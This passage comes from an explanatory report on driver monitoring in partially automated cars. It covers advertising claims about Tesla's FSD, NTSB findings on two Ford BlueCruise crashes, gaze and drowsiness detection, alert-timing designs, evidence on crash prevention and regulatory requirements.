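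The driver responded faster than the average in the simulator studies and still crashed, so a late warning may help little even when the driver responds. Xiaomi's log also contains a distraction alert about 16 minutes earlier and a reminder to hold the wheel about eight minutes earlier, but neither establishes where the driver was looking just before the obstacle warning. A driver watching the road might have seen the roadworks before the software detected them.

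### What the advertising promises

Drivers' expectations come from names and advertisements as well as experience. Mueller and colleagues note that some people may expect partially automated cars to drive themselves because of how companies name and advertise them. The name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" implies that the car drives itself but also that a person must supervise it. After the Xiaomi crash, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate their systems' abilities in advertising.

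At the NTSB's March 2026 hearing on the two Ford crashes, Homendy showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed. The Associated Press reports that she accused carmakers of marketing these systems as safety improvements that let people focus elsewhere.

In its July 2026 letter about poor visibility, NHTSA asked Tesla to assess 15 public statements, four of them by Musk. Tesla must say whether each statement matches what the system was designed to do and what it has been shown to do in testing or use. It must also say whether the statement implies more automation than the system has, and whether Tesla has revised or clarified the statement or plans to.

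Several of the statements directly concern driver supervision. When a user asked whether they could text while using FSD, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". He also shared a video of a driver who makes espresso, leans the seat back until the wheel is out of reach and talks about taking a nap. A Tesla video shows drivers dancing and handling objects while the car drives.

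Other statements concern the conditions in which the nine crashes under investigation happened. When someone posted that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk answered that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla wrote that FSD can drive in a whiteout. NHTSA notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for intervening. It has not found that any statement caused a crash, and the letter does not show which statements those drivers had seen.

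Carmakers reply that they make the driver's responsibility clear. Tesla does so in its manual and on the car's screen, and its web page that promises "Drives for You" has a footnote requiring active supervision. This reply is fair when a driver sends messages or takes a nap, and it can matter in court.

This explanation is less convincing for drivers who are trying to supervise. Michael Graham, the NTSB's vice chairman, pointed out that carmakers disclose the difficulty with stationary vehicles only in owner's manuals, which many people never read in full. Better instructions may not be enough. In the Swedish experiments, 60 of the 76 drivers had classroom training on the system's limits, and all of them received reminders when they looked away too much. Victor and colleagues found that neither measure prevented the crashes. Those drivers had not seen an advertisement for the system, but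 half an hour of faultless driving led many of them to expect the car to stop.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for any research on whether customers' expectations match what FSD can do in poor visibility. It has also asked for Tesla's studies of how quickly drivers react when they have to intervene, and for a list of the activities Tesla considers acceptable while FSD is on.

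## How does driver monitoring judge attention?

A driver monitoring system infers attention from signs that usually accompany it, such as force on the steering wheel or the direction of the eyes, because nothing in a car can measure attention directly. The inference can be wrong even when the measurement is correct. For example, the Swedish test drivers who hit a balloon car while looking straight at it would have passed almost any check of their eyes.

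### What the steering wheel can measure

Many earlier systems relied on a sensor that measures torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. Hands on the wheel add small forces that differ from those of the car's steering motor, and the software uses them to infer that the driver is holding on. In the Mach-E's hands-required mode, a visual reminder appears after 15 seconds without these forces, during which a car at 70 mph travels about 470 metres.

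The steering-torque sensor can misjudge attention in both directions. A driver who holds the wheel lightly on a straight road may apply almost no torque and get a reminder despite watching the traffic closely, while a driver who reads a message with one hand resting on the wheel gets no reminder.

The Ford driver in San Antonio received two hands-on reminders earlier in his trip, when the car switched out of hands-free mode. The NTSB found that he applied force to the wheel within two seconds both times. This shows that he noticed the reminders but doesn't show whether he was watching the road. In 2020 the NTSB again recommended that six carmakers that relied on steering-wheel torque alone to judge attention find a more effective method. It rates five of the six responses as acceptable.

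### From an infrared image to a direction of gaze

A camera comes closer to measuring attention because it can estimate where the driver is looking. The estimate takes several steps, each of which can add an error.

The camera usually works with infrared light from small lamps near the driver. People can't see this light, so it can illuminate a face at night without dazzling anyone. A neural network finds the face in the image and marks landmarks on it, such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose. Software then fits a three-dimensional model of a head to these points, which gives the head pose, meaning how far the head has turned and tilted. Finally, the software locates the pupils and estimates how far the eyes have turned within the head. For a sideways glance, roughly,

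gaze angle = head angle + eye angle

If a driver turns their head 5 degrees to the right and their eyes another 25, their gaze is 30 degrees to the right, perhaps on the central screen. Software that tracked only the head would estimate the gaze at 5 degrees, which is still on the road.

Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) calls a glance made mainly with the eyes a "lizard" movement and one made mainly with the head an "owl" movement. When something hides the eyes, a system can rely on the head alone, but the European Commission notes that this gives only a rough estimate and can get the direction wrong. In the San Antonio crash, for example, Ford's camera saved one image of the driver, two seconds before impact. According to the gaze record, he was looking at the screen at that moment, but his head was facing forward and had turned only slightly to the right.

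Ford's gaze estimate can be off by about 4 degrees even when both eyes are visible. At 50 metres, that error is about 3.6 metres, the width of a highway lane. The camera can detect that a driver is looking through the windscreen, but not whether the driver is looking at the stopped car ahead or at the empty lane beside it.

### From gaze to braking

Because the gaze estimate is imprecise, the software sorts it into large zones. Ford's include the windscreen, the instrument cluster, the upper and lower parts of the central screen, the side windows and the footwells. Only looking at the windscreen counts as attentive. A timer runs while the gaze is in any other zone, and the car's response escalates the longer the driver looks away.

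| Stage | Response on the 2022 Mach-E |
|---|---|
| After 5 seconds | A visual alert, with a chime unless the driver is looking at the instrument cluster |
| After 8 seconds | A chime as well, if the first alert was only visual |
| Later | Continuous sound, and an alert that the driver can feel |
| Last | Braking to about 6 mph, or to a stop if the lane lines are not visible |

Other carmakers also use a lockout, which prevents a driver who ignores alerts from switching the assistance back on for some time.

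The 5-second limit is a compromise, because a shorter one would interrupt drivers who are checking a junction or reading a sign to the side, and a longer one would let the car travel even further with nobody watching.

### Eyelids and sleepiness

A camera can also measure how far the eyes are open. One common measure of drowsiness, PERCLOS, is the share of time the eyelids cover at least 80% of the eye. In an invented example, an alert driver blinks 15 times a minute and each blink covers the eye for 0.1 seconds, which gives a PERCLOS of 2.5%. A sleepy driver whose eyes close 10 times a minute for 0.6 seconds each time has a PERCLOS of 10%.

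Longer closures are easier to interpret. Euro NCAP treats a closure of one to two seconds as a microsleep and one of three seconds or more as sleep. For drowsiness, it expects the system to detect the problem by the time the driver passes level 7 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, a nine-step scale on which people rate their own sleepiness. Developers have no direct measure of drowsiness to compare the camera's results with, so they depend on tired people's own reports.

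Eyes also differ in how wide they open. Euro NCAP requires systems to work for eyelid openings from 6 to 12 millimetres, measured when the driver is awake. An eye that normally opens 12 millimetres has a gap of 2.4 millimetres when it is 80% closed. If the software used that gap as the limit for everyone, it would count a 6-millimetre eye as closed when the lid was only 60% of the way down. The software therefore has to learn what is normal for each driver, and Euro NCAP allows it up to ten minutes at the start of a trip to learn to detect impairment.

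Looking down lowers the eyelids, as sleepiness does. In the image from San Antonio, the driver's left eye appeared closed and his right eye partly open. He was probably looking down at the screen, but software that measured only his eyelids could have classified him as sleepy.

The monitoring camera in the two Fords was not designed to detect drowsiness. Ford has a separate function for that, but it looks for changes in how the driver steers, so it can't help when BlueCruise is steering.

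### Alcohol and wandering thoughts

Most impairment is harder to detect than sleep because an impaired driver may still look at the road. The driver in Philadelphia was impaired by alcohol, and Ford's system recorded her gaze on the windscreen throughout the last five seconds.

Researchers have tried to detect a wandering mind from gaze patterns. People who are concentrating on a conversation or a mental task tend to stare at the middle of the road and scan less. Kircher, Ahlstrom and Kircher, in *Comparison of Two Eye-Gaze Based Real-Time Driver Distraction Detection Algorithms*, describe a method that uses the share of gaze falling in a small circle around the road centre. The method treats the driver as visually distracted if that share is below 58% over a minute, and as distracted by thought if it is above 92%. The upper limit can leave little margin above normal driving, in which drivers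 averaged 70 to 80% in one study on real roads but over 90% in a simulator.

NHTSA included a similar method in a comparison of distraction algorithms. *Temporal Dashboard Gaze Variance (TDGV) Changes for Measuring Cognitive Distraction While Driving* reports that fixation length and eye movement speed both change with mental load, but not in a consistent direction. Safe-D's *Improving Methods to Measure Attentiveness Through Driver Monitoring* concludes that glance location alone is not enough to determine whether a driver is attentive, and that software should at least also consider speed.

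### Three ways to time a distraction

Cameras measure visual distraction better than other aspects of attention, but the result still depends on how the software adds up glances. The three main designs differ mostly in how they treat a brief look back at the road.

Ford uses a single timer that measures the current glance away and resets to zero when the driver looks at the windscreen for at least 0.2 seconds. The design is simple and avoids many unnecessary alerts, but it keeps no record of earlier glances.

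A cumulative window adds up the time a driver spends looking away from the road over a longer period. Euro NCAP's threshold for repeated short glances is a total of 10 seconds away from the road within 30 seconds. According to Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2025), an episode of repeated glances ends only when the driver has looked at the road long enough to take in the situation fully. The NTSB gives this reset time as 2 seconds. Euro NCAP's current *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) uses the reset time in each manufacturer's design, and manufacturers may also propose other ways to detect repeated glances.

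The third design, a refilling buffer, comes from an algorithm called AttenD. The buffer holds at most 2 seconds. It drains while the driver looks away and refills while the driver looks at the road, after a delay of 0.1 seconds that allows the eyes and mind to readjust. Glances at the mirrors or speedometer are free for the first second. If B is the level of the buffer in seconds, and it refills as fast as it drains, then

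after t seconds away: B falls by t, to no less than 0

after t seconds on the road: B rises by t − 0.1, to no more than 2

The driver counts as distracted when B reaches zero. The car then gives a warning, unless it is travelling below 50 km/h or the driver is braking, signalling or steering sharply.

Suppose a driver alternates between one second on a screen and one second on the road. The cumulative window reaches its limit after 19 seconds. The buffer loses a net 0.1 seconds in each cycle and is empty after 21 seconds. Ford's countdown never gets past 1 second, so the driver could continue for an hour without an alert from Ford's system.

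The more sensitive designs warn more often. Kircher and colleagues tested AttenD with seven drivers, who drove an average of 4,350 km each. It gave each driver an average of 564 warnings, or about one every 8 km, although the number varied greatly between drivers. Many of the glances that triggered warnings were probably harmless.

A later version has a separate buffer for each place the driver should check, such as the road, the mirrors and the side windows. *Survey and Synthesis of State of the Art in Driver Monitoring* explains that the requirements can change with the road, so the mirrors matter more as the driver approaches an on-ramp. If any buffer runs empty, the system judges the driver inattentive. This could catch a driver who stares straight ahead and never checks the mirrors, whom all three simpler designs would judge attentive.

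### The last five seconds in San Antonio

The gaze record from San Antonio can be used to compare the designs on a real crash. In the final five seconds, the driver looked at the screen three times and at the road three times. The table shows what each timer would have read at the end of each glance, assuming AttenD's buffer was full at the start.

| Looking at | Duration | Ford's countdown (alert at 5 s) | Total time away (alert at 10 s) | AttenD buffer (alert at 0 s) |
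|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 0.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 s | 1.4 s | 0.9 s |
| Screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s | 3.0 s | 0 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 s | 3.0 s | 0.3 s |
| Screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 4.0 s | 0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s | 0 s | 4.0 s | 0.1 s |

These durations come from the NTSB's analysis. Elsewhere in its report, the NTSB says the road glances totaled no more than 0.4 seconds, which would make the pattern worse.

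Ford's countdown never reached a third of the time needed to trigger an alert. Each glance at the screen was also shorter than the 2-second maximum recommended in NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices, so a stricter limit on single glances would not necessarily have helped. The danger arose because the driver looked away 80% of the time and never looked at the road long enough to recognise a stopped car.

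AttenD's buffer would have emptied 2.3 seconds before impact, when the Ford was about 77 metres from the Honda. A driver who took one second to respond and then braked fully would still have hit the Honda, but at about 44 mph instead of 75.

The result under Euro NCAP's rule depends on the driver's earlier glances. Ford's system had already alerted him twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for 5 or 8 seconds without a break. The NTSB adds these glances to the 4 seconds in the table and concludes that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That seems slightly too high, because most of the first long glance must have happened more than 30 seconds before the crash. But by the second alert, the two long glances alone totaled at least 10 seconds within a 30-second period.

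Looking at the road for 2 seconds would have reset the count, but the public record doesn't show whether the driver did so between the glances.

| Looks at the road of 2 seconds or more | Warning under the 10-second rule |
|---|---|
| None between the two alerts | At least 8 seconds before impact |
| One between the alerts, none after the second | About 2.6 seconds before impact if the second long glance lasted 8 seconds, possibly none if it lasted 5 |
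| One between the alerts and one after the second | None |

Euro NCAP's rule would therefore probably have treated this driver more strictly than Ford's did, but it might not have warned him in time. If he never looked at the road for 2 seconds between Ford's alerts, the warning would have come no later than Ford's second alert, and about six seconds before it if both long glances lasted 8 seconds. Afterwards, 0.4-second glances at the road would not have ended the episode under Euro NCAP's rule, whereas each one reset the timer on the Ford. The NTSB concluded that a timer that brief glances can reset does not effectively limit distraction.

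### Attentive, with high confidence

Besides running the countdown, Ford's software assesses the driver more broadly from gaze patterns over time and assigns a confidence level to its assessment. In San Antonio, it rated the driver attentive throughout the last five seconds, with medium to high confidence. In Philadelphia, it gave the same rating with high confidence.

The two errors have different causes. In San Antonio, the gaze tracking appears to have worked, since the same module recorded the glances at the screen. The software went wrong in the next step, when it misjudged attention from a correct record of gaze, so better cameras would not have fixed the error.

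In Philadelphia, the software probably estimated the direction of the driver's gaze correctly but misjudged what the driver was looking at. The NTSB recreated the driver's position in another Mach-E and found that the system could not distinguish attention to the road from attention to an object in the same line of sight. A gaze estimate gives a direction but no distance. In principle, a system could infer distance from the angle between the eyes, which turn inwards to focus on something close. That angle is about 6 degrees for an object 60 cm away and almost zero for a car 50 metres ahead, but an estimate that can be off by 4 degrees is hardly precise enough to tell them apart reliably. A system could also detect the object itself, if it is in the camera's view.

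Like the software that watches the road, driver monitoring software interprets images and can attach high confidence to a wrong answer. Its confidence scores are even harder to check. To calibrate a car detector, engineers compare its scores with images in which people have marked the cars. Kircher and colleagues point out that distraction has no generally accepted ground truth, so nobody can say for certain how often an "attentive" rating is right. Engineers can measure whether the software found the correct gaze zone, but this doesn't show whether the driver was paying attention.

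### Glasses, darkness and different faces

Even finding the gaze zone is difficult with some drivers. To get good tracking in the AttenD study, Kircher and colleagues recruited only people without glasses, beards or heavy mascara. They used an older tracker, in a 2007 Saab, but frames and reflections still obscure the eyes, and the driver in San Antonio was wearing glasses.

In a small, recent test by the NTSB, Ford's system assigned the driver's gaze to the correct zone for all five points the driver looked at, including two just below the windscreen. This is a good result, but the conditions were easy, with one person in a parked car and nothing blocking the view.

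Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol sets a much wider range:

| Condition | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Drivers aged 16 to 80, with any skin tone from very light to very dark | Work |
| Light from 1 lux (a dark night) to 100,000 lux (bright sun) | Work |
| Clear glasses, including thick frames | Work |
| Face masks, short or long beards | Work |
| Very dark sunglasses | Work, or tell the driver within ten seconds that it can't |

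How well the camera can see through glasses depends on how much of its infrared light the lenses let through. Lenses that look dark to a person can be almost clear to the camera, and the reverse is also possible. The rule for dark sunglasses addresses silent failure, because the driver at least learns that the monitoring has stopped.

These are requirements, so a pass doesn't show how much accuracy differs between, for example, drivers with and without thick-framed glasses. Manufacturers document performance themselves, including how often their systems detect each state. Laboratories then check a sample, with the test driver wearing one randomly chosen accessory in each test. These checks can expose a false claim but can easily miss a weakness that affects few people. If a system fails for 5% of drivers, there is a 60% chance that ten randomly chosen drivers would include none of them.

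The track tests also leave out one of the hardest conditions, because Euro NCAP tells laboratories not to drive towards or away from the sun in direct sunlight, and to avoid strong shadows. This makes the results easier to repeat. On the road, however, low sun can light one side of a driver's face strongly, including with infrared, and leave the other in shadow. It can also blind the forward camera, so the car's cameras may fail to detect both the road and the driver's eyes on the same stretch of highway.

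## Does driver monitoring prevent crashes?

A driver monitoring system can prevent a crash only by changing what the driver does or, if the driver ignores every alert, by slowing the car. It therefore has to do more than measure gaze correctly.

### From alert to avoided crash

Suppose the car's perception has missed a stopped vehicle while the driver is looking at a screen. Monitoring prevents the crash only if each of these steps succeeds:

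1. The system detects the inattention.
2. The alert comes while there is still time to stop or steer.
3. The driver looks at the road.
4. The driver recognises the hazard and realises that the car will not respond.
5. The driver brakes or steers well enough.

The chance of preventing the crash is the product of each step's probability of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. With invented values of 0.8, 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, that chance is 26%. Raising the chance of detection from 0.8 to 1 would increase it to 32%, but raising the chance of a timely alert from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase it to 47%.

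The Ford driver in San Antonio received his second alert 8 seconds before impact, when he was about 270 metres from the Honda. He could have stopped in that distance even after a five-second delay, so the first two steps had succeeded. Three seconds later he was looking at the screen again. The driver in Philadelphia had also received an alert, 26 seconds before her crash, according to the NTSB.

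Monitoring can also affect how often drivers look away. They may look away less if they expect an alert, or more if they rely on one.

| Step | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| Detection | Whether the system finds the right gaze zone, but not attention itself |
| Timing | How long each design waits before it alerts |
| Looking up | How fast drivers respond to an alert, and sometimes where they look |
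| Understanding | Little outside track tests and simulators |
| Acting | Takeover times, mostly in simulators |
| Fewer crashes with partial automation | Apparently nothing published |

### What drivers learn from reminders

The Tesla study by Mueller and colleagues comes closest to showing how drivers respond to alerts over time. Its 14 drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). The drivers usually responded within about three seconds. Only 72 warnings escalated, and in 16 of those cases the car locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. One driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts.

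Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. Around the reminders, drivers looked away more and took both hands off the wheel more often, so a carmaker that tracked only escalations would wrongly conclude that its drivers had become much more attentive. The drivers in the study had learned to pass the system's attention check, which at the time measured only steering torque. Mueller concluded that escalating alerts are very effective at changing behaviour, but that carmakers need better safeguards so that this change makes drivers more attentive.

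The Volvo trial by Reagan and colleagues included an unplanned test of stronger warnings. Before group C started driving, a software update made the hands-on-wheel warning turn from amber to red and added increasingly urgent sounds. With Pilot Assist on, these drivers had both hands off the wheel at most 2% of the time, but they still handled objects about a third of the time. These episodes lasted 18 to 19 seconds on average, compared with 10 to 13 seconds when they drove manually.

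Much of group C's object-handling total came from simply holding a phone, which drivers can do without looking at it. The groups also differed in other ways, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the new warning. It does show that drivers can keep a hand on the wheel while occupied with something else.

### Cameras compared with steering-wheel sensors

On real trips, the torque sensor has both missed inattention and given needless reminders. On the trip that ended in the 2016 Williston crash, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and the car detected the driver's force on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. In the Tesla study, about half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

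A camera avoids both problems, and the NTSB considers Ford's combination of camera and torque sensor an improvement on torque alone. But nobody appears to have published a comparison of crash rates between similar cars with the two kinds of monitoring. This would be difficult because carmakers often introduce a camera together with hands-free driving, so the driver gets better monitoring but also has less to do. A fair test would add the camera and keep the requirement to hold the wheel.

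According to *Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving*, driver monitoring is only as effective as the safeguards it supports, such as attention reminders.

### Why nobody has counted the prevented crashes

Glances are much easier to study than crashes because they happen all the time. The drivers in the Tesla study covered 12,000 miles, far too few to detect a reduction in major collisions. Suppose a car has one major collision every 6 million miles, the rate Tesla gives for FSD, and better monitoring would prevent a fifth of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, researchers would need roughly 2 billion miles of driving without the better monitoring, enough to record about 350 collisions, and another 2 billion miles with it.

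Surveys reach more people but depend on their judgement. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, asked 3,475 owners about a camera system that also works in ordinary driving. Among those who used it, 19% believed an alert had helped them avoid a crash, but drivers can't know what would have happened without the alert. Only 1.7% of the owners Subaru invited completed the survey, and most respondents were men over 60.

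The possible benefit is also uncertain because officials undercount distraction and fatigue. British police recorded distraction as a factor in 6.4% of fatal collisions and fatigue in 3.3%, and TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring* calls both figures almost certain underestimates. Cox and colleagues cite official US figures for 2023 that total about 3,900 deaths from distraction and fatigue, and research estimates of about 16,000 a year. If every car had a system that prevented 26% of these deaths, as in the invented example, about 1,000 lives a year would be saved based on the official count and about 4,200 based on the higher estimate. Most US cars with monitoring cameras use them only during partial automation, so the present benefit must be much smaller.

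NHTSA's research has not shown whether driver monitoring prevents crashes. At its public meeting in November 2025, the agency described a project to review studies of driver monitoring and identify the main risks. It was still working on safety analyses and had yet to draft a report, according to a law firm's summary on LexBlog. *NHTSA's Distraction Research In Progress*, a set of slides by the agency's Jeff Dressel, lists a more directly relevant project but gives no results. That project uses recordings of everyday driving to relate glance patterns to crash risk. If that relationship proved reliable, researchers could estimate crashes from changes in glances.

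NHTSA also wants to study monitoring in Level 2 cars directly. *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment; Driver Monitoring System* (NHTSA, 2025) proposes focus groups with 144 people and 55-minute road drives with 120 others. The agency writes that without the study it will not know how well these systems detect distraction and unintended uses. *NHTSA Seeks Data on Driver L2/DMS Interactions* (Driving Vision News, 2026) reports that the agency was still seeking approval in April 2026. One drive per person could show how people respond to alerts but would miss the adaptation that Mueller and colleagues observed over a month.

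### The Autopilot investigation

The largest body of evidence about weak monitoring comes from NHTSA's defect investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. In August 2021 the agency opened a preliminary evaluation of 11 crashes involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. In June 2022 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22002, which examined how well Autopilot kept drivers engaged.

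NHTSA published its findings in April 2024 in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. They set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on or was unrelated to the crash, or the evidence was inconclusive. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died in those crashes.

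For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

Investigators could also determine the driver's response in 135 crashes. In 82% of them, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, yet these drivers had met Autopilot's criteria for engagement. The agency concluded that Tesla was an outlier among carmakers because it combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with automation that drivers could use very freely.

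The findings support the conclusion that many of these crashes were avoidable and that Autopilot's monitoring had not kept the drivers ready to avoid them. The 82% does not mean that most Autopilot drivers were inattentive, because drivers who braked in time mostly avoided a crash and were not in the sample. The table also does not show how many crashes better alerts would have prevented. If a hazard is visible for six seconds before a crash and the alert comes after five, the driver has one second to react.

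### Did the recall work?

Tesla filed the recall for 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023. According to Digital Trends, the software update made visual alerts more prominent and Autosteer simpler to switch on and off. It also added checks on the driver and let the car suspend Autosteer for people who repeatedly failed to stay engaged. By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure doesn't show whether the update prevented crashes.

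On 25 April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, to examine whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars and concerns from the agency's tests, and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that in one NHTSA test, in which the cabin camera could not see the driver, the update did not change when warnings began. The test covered only one condition, but it is one in which drivers most need a backup.

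The 20 crashes were frontal crashes, losses of grip, or crashes after the driver had apparently switched off the steering assistance by accident. In the year to August 2023, the agency had counted 216 crashes of these kinds, or about 17 a month. At that rate, there would have been about 75 between the recall and the query. Many cars received the update later, and crash reports take time to arrive, so the lower count does not show that the update prevented the other crashes.

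The recall could have provided the large study that researchers lack. If each of the 2 million cars drove 1,000 miles on Autopilot before the update and 1,000 after it, they would cover the 2 billion miles needed in each period. Because the update reached cars at different times, analysts could also compare cars with and without it during the same weeks. They would need total crashes per car as well as crashes on Autopilot, in case stricter alerts led people to use Autopilot less. Tesla has much of the necessary data, but no such analysis is public. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result more than two and a half years after opening its query.

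### Sleeping drivers and version 15

The dispute has since widened from Autopilot to FSD. On 10 September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois wrote to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, asking him to act on Tesla drivers who fall asleep. The letter cites 43 videos collected by NBC News, 17 of them from 2026 (Reuters, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, Claims Journal, 2026). Krishnamoorthi also asked whether NHTSA had evaluated how Tesla's safeguards work when the cabin camera can't see the driver well.

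The videos can't show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many trips went unfilmed. They also don't always establish that the person was asleep or which software the car was running. Even so, a few genuine cases would be a serious finding. Closed eyes are among the easiest signs for a camera to detect, so a system that misses them is unlikely to catch subtler inattention. A month after the letter, the driver in the Fairfield crash told police he had been asleep with FSD on.

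One possible gap in Tesla's camera-based monitoring is that it does not activate in poor light, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes, according to the manual as reported by Digital Trends. November's version 15 of FSD makes camera monitoring available to more drivers in hats and sunglasses, but also makes it less strict in the driving profiles for higher speeds, according to release notes reproduced by Teslarati.

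The first change should help with detection, if the camera can judge those drivers accurately. The second could delay alerts at higher speeds, when the car travels farther each second. For example, if the car alerted a driver after 5 seconds at 65 mph but after 7 seconds at 80 mph, the distance it travelled before the alert would rise from 145 to 250 metres. These numbers are invented, since Tesla has not published the real ones. Fewer alerts might make drivers more willing to heed the remaining ones, but Tesla has released no evidence that this outweighs the delay.

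### Annoyance, privacy and false reassurance

Drivers may switch off a system that annoys them or ignore its alerts. In the Subaru survey, 97% of users had received at least one distraction alert in the previous 30 days, and 28% had received ten or more. Only 4% of owners had turned the system off in their profile, mostly because it gave too many alerts or annoyed them, and 70% said they would want it again. This is evidence that most drivers will not reject monitoring, although people who dislike the system may have been less likely to answer.

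Some of the alerts that drivers considered false were probably correct. When describing alerts they received while they felt they were not distracted, 37% of drivers mentioned adjusting or looking at the navigation, radio or climate controls. Alerts during lane changes, which 52% mentioned, were more likely to be errors. Cox and colleagues suggest that explaining which behaviours trigger an alert could make drivers more willing to accept it.

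The privacy objection is that a camera watching a driver's face could produce records for insurers, employers or the police. But the car can judge gaze without identifying the driver. The Subaru needs a driver profile to adjust seats and mirrors by facial recognition, but not to monitor the driver. In San Antonio, the NTSB reconstructed the driver's last glances from only five seconds of gaze-zone data and a single image. A carmaker could keep that much after a crash and delete everything else, though researchers would then have little information about the alerts that worked.

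False reassurance is a harder problem because it could cancel some of the benefit of monitoring. A driver who goes ten minutes without an alert may conclude that they are paying enough attention. The behavior of the Tesla drivers who learned the timing of the reminders is largely consistent with this. However, drivers also grow complacent from watching the automation succeed, and no study has separated the two effects.

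Most systems also do nothing for a driver whose eyes are on the road but whose mind is elsewhere. According to the National Law Review, NHTSA has proposed a 48-driver study of "contextual" monitoring, which considers heart rate, vehicle handling and whether the driver glances at hazards. This might identify a driver who stares past a pedestrian. But the system can detect that a driver has missed a hazard only if the car has detected the hazard itself. In a silent failure, such as when the car doesn't detect a stopped vehicle, the system wouldn't check whether the driver had looked at it.

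### Limits that don't rely on catching inattention

The NTSB considers designs that keep drivers involved a stronger approach than warnings against inattention. One example is cooperative steering, in which the driver can make small corrections without switching the system off and the car holds its lane less precisely. The NTSB cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) in which cooperative steering improved engagement. In NHTSA's tests, Autopilot instead resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off. This may have contributed to crashes in which drivers didn't realise they had turned Autosteer off. In 43 of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA analysed in detail, the impact came less than five seconds later.

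Cooperative steering works only while drivers hold the wheel, and the evidence for it is mixed. Volvo's updates also let drivers steer more without interrupting Pilot Assist, but the drivers who used the updated software (group C) were the most distracted of the three groups. Simply requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not prevent the crashes in the Swedish track tests.

The two Ford crashes show how differently the other limits would have worked.

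| Limit | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-free driving only on approved highways | Already in force | Already in force |
| AEB that drivers can't turn off | AEB was already on | AEB was already on |
| Speed held to the posted limit | 70 mph instead of 75 | 45 mph instead of 72 |

Restricting partial automation to highways without cross traffic would do more than driver monitoring to prevent crashes like those in Williston and Delray Beach, where trucks crossed the road. But drivers would also lose the system on other roads where it may work well most of the time.

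Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has the best evidence of preventing crashes, and it needs no response from the driver. Keeping it on during partial automation has little downside, so there is a good case for requiring it, even though it would not have changed the outcome of either Ford crash. It still works only if the car detects the obstacle.

A lower speed reduces the energy of a crash even if both the car and the driver fail to notice the obstacle. Ford's cruise control can adjust to posted limits, but BlueCruise drivers don't have to use this function, and those who do can set it to allow up to 20 mph above the limit. In the Philadelphia work zone, the highest setting would have allowed 65 mph, at which a car has 81% as much kinetic energy as at 72 mph. At the posted 45 mph, it has 39% as much.

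## What do regulators and rating bodies require of driver monitoring?

Tesla could relax its monitoring at higher speeds because no US law limits how long a driver may look away. Other countries do set limits. The European Union requires a distraction warning in every new car, many countries apply a UN regulation on Level 2 systems, and a Chinese standard takes effect in January 2027. Rating bodies also set targets, which carmakers can ignore if they accept a poor score.

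| Rule or rating | Force | What the system must detect | First warning | If the driver does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU distraction warning | Law for all new cars and vans | Eyes pointing down, away from the road | 3.5 s at 50 km/h or more, 6 s at 20 km/h or more | No action beyond the warning |
| UN Regulation 171, original version | Law for Level 2 systems | Eyes off the road, hands off the wheel | 5 s for eyes, 5 to 10 s for hands | Start of a safe stop, at most 18 s after the eyes leave the road |
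| China's GB 47955-2026 | Law for Level 2 systems from 1 January 2027 | Eyes off the road, hands off the wheel | A time limit for each stage of warning | Intervention to reduce the risk, and a suitable place to stop |
| Euro NCAP | Rating | Distraction, phone use, sleepiness, other impairment | 3 to 4 s for one long glance, 10 s in any 30 s for short ones | Earlier emergency braking, then an emergency stop |
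| IIHS | Rating | Eyes off the road, hands not ready | 10 s | A third type of alert or slowing by 20 s, then a lockout |
| US federal law | None | Nothing | None | Nothing |

### A warning in every new European car

The EU's driver monitoring requirement has applied to all new cars and vans since 7 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). It covers ordinary driving, so most of the drivers it affects are steering the car themselves.

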